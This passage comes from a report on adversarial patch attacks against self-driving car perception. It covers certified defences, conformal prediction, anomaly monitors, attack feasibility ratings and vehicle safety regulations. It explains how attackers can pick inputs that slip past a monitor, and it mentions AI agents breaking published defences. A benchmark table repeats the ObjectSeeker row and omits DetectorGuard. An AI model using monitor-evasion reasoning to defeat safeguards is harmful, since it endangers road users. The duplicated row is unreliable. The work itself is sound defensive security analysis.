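*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) works without the alert. It divides the image with evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. Any line that misses the patch gives one view without it, and the detector may still find the object there. Running the defence doesn't require knowing the patch's size or shape, but certifying it does, because nobody can certify a system against a patch of unlimited size.

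The different views produce many duplicate boxes, so ObjectSeeker discards a box from a view if a box from the full image covers more than a set share of it. An attacker might exploit this by making the detector draw a false box on the full image that displaces a good one. The proof limits how much this can achieve. Suppose a pedestrian takes up 100 units of area, and a view without the patch gives a box of 65 units, with 60 on the pedestrian and 5 outside. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a false box must cover more than 39 of the 65 units to displace it. At most 5 of those can be outside the pedestrian, so the false box must cover more than 34 units of the pedestrian.

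ObjectSeeker guarantees a box that has the right label and covers more than a chosen share of the object. It certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, and reduced clean performance by about 1 per cent. But the guarantee doesn't limit the box's size, so a box covering the entire road would also meet it. A planner that uses the box to estimate a pedestrian's distance could therefore be badly wrong. Neither defence's guarantee covers attacks that create objects that aren't there.

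### The certified defences in the 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues included both systems in their comparison of patch defences. They pasted one, two or three patches made with the T-SEA attack method into each image and measured the AP for detecting people. The table also includes NutNet, the empirical defence that did best in their main comparison.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
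|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32.20% | 29.83% | 43.67% | 41.04% |
| **ObjectSeeker** | 69.16% | 68.91% | 71.45% | 71.03% |
| **ObjectSeeker** | 69.16% | 68.91% | 71.45% | 71.03% |
| **NutNet** | 87.42% | 84.04% | 86.12% | 83.57% |

The certified defences helped a great deal but scored 15 to 19 points below NutNet against one patch. Adding a second patch barely affected them. Their proofs cover only one patch, so the two-patch result is an observation about T-SEA patches, not a guarantee. Zheng and colleagues give no results for these defences with three patches, and note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

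These results are for a passive adversary, and an attacker who adapts to NutNet can lower its score, whereas a certificate sets a minimum that holds against every attack within its threat model. AP is also a poor measure of the certified defences because it counts a detection only if the box closely matches the object. A box that covers part of the object is enough to meet their guarantees, and an alert with no box is enough to meet DetectorGuard's.

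### What lies outside the certificate

Larger patches reduce the number of images a defence can certify, even when the defender knows their size. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1 per cent for a patch 64 pixels square and 20.5 per cent for one 112 pixels square, which covers a quarter of the image. A full outfit of patterned clothing, like the one that defeated nine empirical defences, is even harder to certify against, because a mask that hides the pattern also hides most of the person.

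Several patches are also harder to certify against than one of the same total area. PatchCleanser certified 63.2 per cent of 500 test images against one patch covering 2 per cent of the image, but 45.8 per cent against two patches covering 1 per cent each. For two patches, the tester has to check combinations of four masks instead of two. With 36 masks, that raises the number of distinct combinations from 666 to 82,251. In the *MRCert* tests, neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

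Signal injection breaks a different assumption, that every pixel outside the patch is unchanged. The coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference run across the whole image, so a small mask cannot cover them. TPatch, a printed pattern activated by sound, might fit under a mask, but the sound also blurs the rest of the image. A bright screen can also change pixels outside the patch if the camera darkens the whole frame in response. A certificate for the camera does not cover false lidar points.

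Both detector certificates apply to one frame at a time. As a car approaches a pedestrian, some frames may be certified and others not, and the attacker can concentrate on the uncertified ones. A tracker may carry a detection through the uncertified frames, or it may keep reporting an object in a place it has left. Even a correct label in every frame doesn't prove that the car brakes in time, so the effect on the car's path needs its own proof or a closed-loop test.

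Certified accuracy is also an average over a set of test images. If 62 per cent of them have certificates, an attacker can look for the kinds of scene that make up the other 38 per cent, so a car may be safe in fewer than 62 per cent of attacks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a common way to obtain a statistical guarantee. It replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one.

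Suppose a team has 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each image, the team calculates a score equal to 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a high score means the classifier did badly. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold, q. For a new image, the system reports every label whose score is q or less.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. The argument works for any classifier, though a poor one will need large sets. But it requires that nothing sets the new image apart from the rest, which is already doubtful for successive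 frames from one drive.

An attacker can break the guarantee by choosing the new image for its score. Say a label's score is one minus the system's confidence in it, and the highest score allowed, q, is 0.7. The system then reports every label with a confidence of at least 0.3. A patch that reduces the confidence in "pedestrian" to 0.1 raises its score to 0.9, so "pedestrian" drops out of the set. If the patch works every time, the set never includes the right label on attacked images. The overall average may hardly change. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and the set includes the right label on 90 per cent of the others, the overall figure is still 89.9 per cent.

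The team could add patched images to the calibration data. This restores the guarantee against a passive adversary, who keeps using the same kind of patch in the same proportion of images. But an active adversary can compute a new patch after the team has set the threshold.

Researchers have also developed versions for bounded attacks. If no permitted attack can raise the correct label's score by more than Δ, the system reports every label with a score up to q + Δ. A correct label that would score below q on the clean image then scores below q + Δ on the attacked one, so the 90 per cent guarantee still holds, even if the attacker knows the method. Researchers can find Δ with randomised smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the image so that a small change to the image can move the average only slightly. They can also use formal verification software to calculate how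 far the network's output can move.

This guarantee makes the system's answer less useful. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.62 for "pedestrian", 0.22 for "cyclist", 0.12 for "sign" and 0.04 for "bin". With q = 0.7, the system reports only "pedestrian". If Δ is 0.2, it has to report every label with a confidence of at least 0.1, which adds "cyclist" and "sign". If Δ is 0.3, it reports every label for every image, which gives the planner no information. Smoothing also requires running the network many times for each image.

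Patches are a particular problem because the attacker controls their pixels completely, so Δ can be close to 1. Masking parts of the image can avoid this. The team would calibrate with each image's highest score under any single mask, and the system would report a label if its score under at least one mask was low enough. One mask hides the patch, so the correct label's lowest score under attack can't exceed its highest score on the clean image. The 90 per cent guarantee then holds for any patch that fits under a mask, but the sets are larger and an attacker can fill them with wrong labels.

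All these versions limit what the attacker can do to the pixels, but they still assume that the scene is typical. The guarantee allows the set to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and those errors may be concentrated in one kind of scene, such as pedestrians at dusk. An attacker who waits for dusk can then succeed much more than 10 per cent of the time while staying within the limits on the patch.

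### Anomaly monitors

An anomaly monitor scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A team might set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1 per cent of a sample of normal images. If future normal images are exchangeable with that sample, the team can guarantee a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. This guarantee does not limit how many attacks the monitor will miss.

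The detection rate in a supplier's brochure is usually an average over a collection of known attacks, so it applies only to attackers who draw from a similar collection. An informed attacker looks for an input that fools the model without raising the alarm, and the detector of manipulated digits described earlier failed completely against such an attacker. Lowering the threshold makes this search harder but causes more false alarms, and it gives no guarantee unless the team can prove how far an attacker can reduce the score.

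For patches, certified detection provides such a proof. The monitor applies one mask at a time and raises an alarm if any of them changes the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every mask. If a patch makes it give a wrong label, the mask that hides the patch restores the right one, and the change triggers the alarm. The basic method can't certify images that the classifier mislabels, or whose masked versions get different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends it to some of these images.

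Detecting an attack is easier to certify than recovering the right label. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier detection method, on ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3 per cent at its most favourable setting. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84 per cent, both methods certified about 60 per cent of images. But an attacker can make Minority Reports, unlike PatchCleanser, raise an alarm every time, and a driverless car then needs another way to decide what is in front of it.

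## Using the result in a risk assessment and a safety case

A car maker has to use test results to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell. It usually explains its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A passive test result can be good evidence, but people misread it when they treat the score as the probability that a real attack will succeed.

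Suppose a safety case claims that a patch beside the road will not make the car hit a pedestrian, and its evidence is that a patch filter stopped 95 per cent of a stored collection of patches. The claim follows only if attackers will use patches like those in the collection and a 5 per cent failure rate is low enough. The first condition is the passive assumption, and the safety case should state it so that a reviewer can challenge it. Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

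### Twenty attempts at 5 per cent

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. It exceeds 50 per cent at the 14th attempt and reaches 95 per cent at the 59th. With a printed patch, repeated attempts take almost no extra effort, because the attacker can leave it up and each passing car is another attempt.

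Attempts are not always independent. Suppose the patch works every time at 5 per cent of junctions and never at the others. Twenty attempts at one randomly chosen junction then have a 5 per cent chance of at least one success. Spreading the twenty attempts across randomly chosen junctions in a large city brings that chance back to about 64 per cent. An attacker who can identify a vulnerable junction beforehand needs only one attempt. A safety case that includes a success rate per attempt should therefore list what varied between the attempts in the test.

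The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. If the chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point after each failed attempt, the attacker has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

### The other 1 per cent

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 9,900 of 10,000 stored attacks. Its detection rate is 99 per cent, provided that attackers draw from the collection at random. If they take a share q of their attacks from the 100 that the monitor missed, and the rest at random, the detection rate is

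0.99 × (1 − q).

At q = 0.5 the monitor catches 49.5 per cent of attacks, and at q = 1 it catches none. The 99 per cent score is the same whatever the value of q, so it does not measure how the monitor would perform against someone who uses only the attacks it misses.

An attacker could find those attacks without understanding how the monitor works. With a copy of the monitor, they could run randomly chosen attacks until one got through, which would take about 100 tries on average and no more than 300 in 95 per cent of cases.

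The attacks that the monitor missed may be harmless. The monitor may have missed them because they barely changed the image, in which case they may not fool the detector either. The useful figure is the number of attacks that both got past the monitor and caused the harm. Multiplying a 1 per cent miss rate by a 5 per cent success rate to get "one in 2,000" does not give this figure, because an attacker will look for attacks that do both.

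### Safety standards that leave attackers out

The rules for road vehicles differ on whether to consider deliberate attackers. The standard closest to perception, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes them. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the designers specified the function incompletely or because the system performs too poorly, like a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and processing algorithms, including driving automation at levels 1 to 5.

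ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would presumably include a driver relying on lane-keeping on a road with no markings. It excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. ISO 26262 covers faults. A manufacturer can therefore follow ISO 21448 in full without testing any attacks, so a buyer cannot infer anything about passive or active adversaries from a claim of conformity with it.

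ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Published in December 2024, it includes chapters on building an assurance argument for an AI system and on re-evaluating that argument while the vehicle is in use. Perception test results fit naturally in these chapters. But according to ISO's summary, it addresses risks from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", and neither the summary nor the introduction mentions attackers. The introduction's table of related publications includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard.

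A team could still reasonably argue that a detector fooled by a patch has an output insufficiency, regardless of who placed the patch, but the stated scope does not require this reading.

### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the main legal requirement for security in the many countries that apply it. It covers cars, vans, lorries and most other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type.

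To get that approval, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". The manufacturer must also do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures, and the authority must refuse approval if it hasn't.

Annex 5 lists several threats that are close to perception attacks: the spoofing of satellite navigation messages, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, for example with a magnet held near a sensor on the gearbox. It does not mention patches or adversarial examples.

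The mitigations in Annex 5 fit perception less well than the threats do. The vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages to counter spoofing, but light reflected from a sign carries no signature to verify. For interference with sensors, the annex prescribes security controls for systems that have remote access. For physical manipulation, it prescribes measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but these can't keep an attacker away from the roadside. The annex also suggests that correlating data from different sources, as sensor fusion does, could help against manipulated sensor data, but the frustum attack defeated sensor fusion. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another that is appropriate.

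The regulation doesn't distinguish between passive and active adversaries, but some of its duties are hard to meet with a single passive test. Manufacturers must keep the risk assessment current, monitor for new threats, and assess whether their defences still work against new ones. They must report to the authority at least once a year and confirm that the defences are still effective. A manufacturer that reruns the same stored patches every year will keep getting the same reassuring result, even if someone has published a patch that defeats the filter.

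### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, published in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change a system's output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must deal with adversarial examples, which the Act names and describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, makes much the same distinction. It separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training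 data.

A computed patch fits paragraph 5 well, but the paragraph doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider could submit a passive test and an assessor could reject it, both citing that phrase.

These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

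Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars. The vehicle type-approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle laws. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many robots, into Section B. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A supplier of car perception systems that advertises "compliance with Article 15" in 2026 is citing a provision that doesn't yet apply and will apply to cars only through other rules.

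### Attacks that fall between the two teams

Safety and security are often handled by separate teams following separate standards, and each team can mistake a perception attack for the other's problem. The safety team can exclude it because it is deliberate, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts. The security team can exclude it because nobody broke into the car, sent it a message or touched its electronics. UN Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and someone reading that narrowly might exclude an attack that uses only a sheet of paper. The table shows how each text would probably treat six events. These readings are interpretations, except where the text names the event.

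| Event | ISO 21448 | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves cover part of a sign** | Covered if the detector copes badly | Not an attack |
| **A driver misuses lane-keeping** | Covered if foreseeable | Not an attack |
| **Someone sends false satellite navigation messages** | Excluded | Named in Annex 5 |
| **Someone injects false lidar points** | Excluded | Probably interference with sensors |
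| **Someone puts up a computed patch** | Probably excluded | Not named, but arguably an "other relevant risk" |
| **Someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet** | Probably excluded as feature abuse | Not named, and hard to call a cyber threat |

The last two rows are the most likely to be left unassigned. Chattopadhyay and Lam's security framework omits attacks on neural networks, so a company that combined it with ISO 21448 would have nobody responsible for adversarial patches.

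In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, a July 2026 blog post from the self-driving truck company PlusAI, Ma argues that functional safety analysis assumes random faults and never considers that an attacker may have crafted the input. The post presents no data, and the company has an interest in the subject, but the scope of ISO 21448 supports the general point. Ma adds that an attacker can trigger a safety monitor to make the vehicle stop, a weakness that DetectorGuard's alerts share.

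The practical remedy is to include each perception attack in both the safety and security analyses and make one person responsible for it. The safety team can work out what happens if the car misses a pedestrian, since the crash is the same whether glare or an adversarial patch caused the miss. The security team then has to estimate how hard it would be to cause that failure on purpose, which can't be inferred from how often it happens by accident.

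### Rating two patch attacks

Security teams make that estimate with an attack feasibility rating. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), ranks risks by combining this rating with the severity of the harm. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that UN Regulation 155 corresponds closely to the standard, so these ratings are likely to appear in an application for approval.

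*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes four ratings for attack feasibility, ranging from high for an attack that takes little effort to very low for one that takes very great effort. The ratings don't depend on how often an attack happens because attackers "don't roll dice" but choose the easiest path, according to *Attack Feasibility*, a guide by the software company itemis. A team therefore can't rate patches as unlikely just because few people have used them on real roads so far.

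One of the three methods recommended in ISO/SAE 21434 uses five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. Software from No Magic gives each factor a number, using values based on ISO/IEC 18045, and adds them up. The result depends on judgement. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies' work under ISO/SAE 21434, point out that the standard makes recommendations but doesn't specify exactly how to determine the rating.

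The following example scores each factor on an invented scale from 0 (easy for the attacker) to 3 (very hard). A total of 0 to 3 means high feasibility, 4 to 7 medium, 8 to 11 low, and 12 to 15 very low. A real assessment would use the official values, which may not weight the factors equally.

The target is a car with a secret patch filter. The fixed patch comes from public code and was made without regard to the filter, while the attacker designs the adaptive patch to defeat the filter. The last column gives the ratings for the adaptive patch after someone has published it as a file that anyone can print.

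| Factor | Fixed patch | Adaptive patch, first time | Adaptive patch, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 1 (days) | 3 (many months) | 0 (an afternoon) |
| **Expertise** | 1 (can run public code) | 3 (machine learning and reverse engineering) | 0 (none) |
| **Knowledge of the car** | 0 (public) | 2 (how the filter behaves) | 0 (now public) |
| **Window of opportunity** | 1 (a few minutes at the roadside) | 1 (the same) | 1 (the same) |
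| **Equipment** | 0 (a print shop) | 2 (a car to practise on, and computing power) | 0 (a print shop) |
| **Total** | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| **Feasibility** | High | Low | High |

The fixed patch is easy to use, but the filter usually stops it. The method measures the effort a successful attack takes, so the team also has to consider how many tries a success would take. If the patch works on one approach in 20 and the attacker can leave it up for a week, the high rating is probably fair.

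UN Regulation 155 directs the approval authority to focus its own tests on risks that the manufacturer has assessed as high, although not exclusively. If the adaptive patch's low initial rating keeps its overall risk low, the authority may never test it, even though it is the attack most likely to beat the filter.

Publication then reduces the total from 11 to 1. The car and the filter are unchanged, but nobody else has to repeat the months of work that one person did. The copied patch is even easier to use than the fixed one, because whoever prints it doesn't have to run any code.

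The last column applies only to cars that share the same detector and filter. In the tests on commercial vehicles described earlier, sign attacks did not transfer well between systems. That protects other manufacturers more than this one, since thousands of its cars may run identical software. The manufacturer can change the filter in an update, which should make the published patch less effective, but someone could then compute a new patch.

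Publication would make less difference to a signal injection attack. A paper can reveal the timing of a laser attack, but anyone copying it still needs a laser and some skill in aiming it. If those requirements kept the scores for equipment, expertise and window of opportunity at 2 each, the copied attack would total 6, a medium rating.

The adaptive rating may also change without any publication. AI agents working on their own have already broken some published defences for image classifiers. If such tools reduced the time and expertise scores to 1 each, the first-time total would fall from 11 to 7 and the rating would become medium. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep the assessment current, but ISO/SAE 21434 isn't explicit about how to update a rating.

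Because a car may stay on the road for 15 years or more, the manufacturer would do better to fill in the last column before approval. It can then plan its response before a copy appears, including how quickly it could send out a new filter and whether the cars would need a restriction in the meantime.

### What the test report should state

When people misread a passive result, it is usually because the report doesn't describe the attacker. Suppose a supplier tests its filter on a closed track with 40 printed patches, and the car approaches a dummy pedestrian 20 times with each patch. The car fails to brake in 40 of the 800 approaches, an average of 5 per cent. A useful report of this test would include at least these entries.

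| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| **Attacker's knowledge of the defence** | None. The team computed every patch against the detector without the filter |
| **Permitted set of attacks** | One flat print, up to 60 centimetres square, with no lights or signals |
| **Attempts allowed** | 20 approaches per patch, with no changes in between |
| **Mean and worst case** | 5 per cent on average, 30 per cent with the worst patch |
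| **Who built the attack** | Two of the supplier's engineers, in two weeks, from public code |
| **Claim** | Covers these patches under these conditions only |

A risk assessment should report the worst case as well as the mean because an attacker can choose the patch. For an even chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 14 attempts with an average patch but only two with the most effective patch, which succeeded in 6 of 20 approaches.

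One patch can look worse than the rest by chance, so the supplier should check whether the difference is real. If all 40 patches were equally effective, the worst of them would often succeed three or four times in 20 approaches. A patch would reach six successes in only about 1 per cent of such tests, so this patch is probably more effective than the others. A fresh set of approaches with it would give a fairer estimate of its success rate. A patch that never succeeded in 20 approaches could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

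The report should name who built the attack, because earlier evaluations showed that designers often fail to break their own defences. It should also state how long they spent on it. Two weeks with public code is a reasonable effort for a passive test but would be weak evidence that no adaptive attack works. If the supplier has a certificate, the report can include it as a separate claim, with the patch size and number of patches it covers.

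A supplier with these results might be tempted to write:

"Our filter blocks 95 per cent of patch attacks."

That sentence covers every patch anyone might make, including those that someone designs to beat the filter, and it leaves out the patch that worked 30 per cent of the time. The test supports this instead:

"We tested 40 printed patches, all made without regard to our filter. The car failed to brake in 5 per cent of approaches on average, and in 30 per cent with the most effective patch. We have not tested patches designed to defeat the filter, and they may succeed more often."
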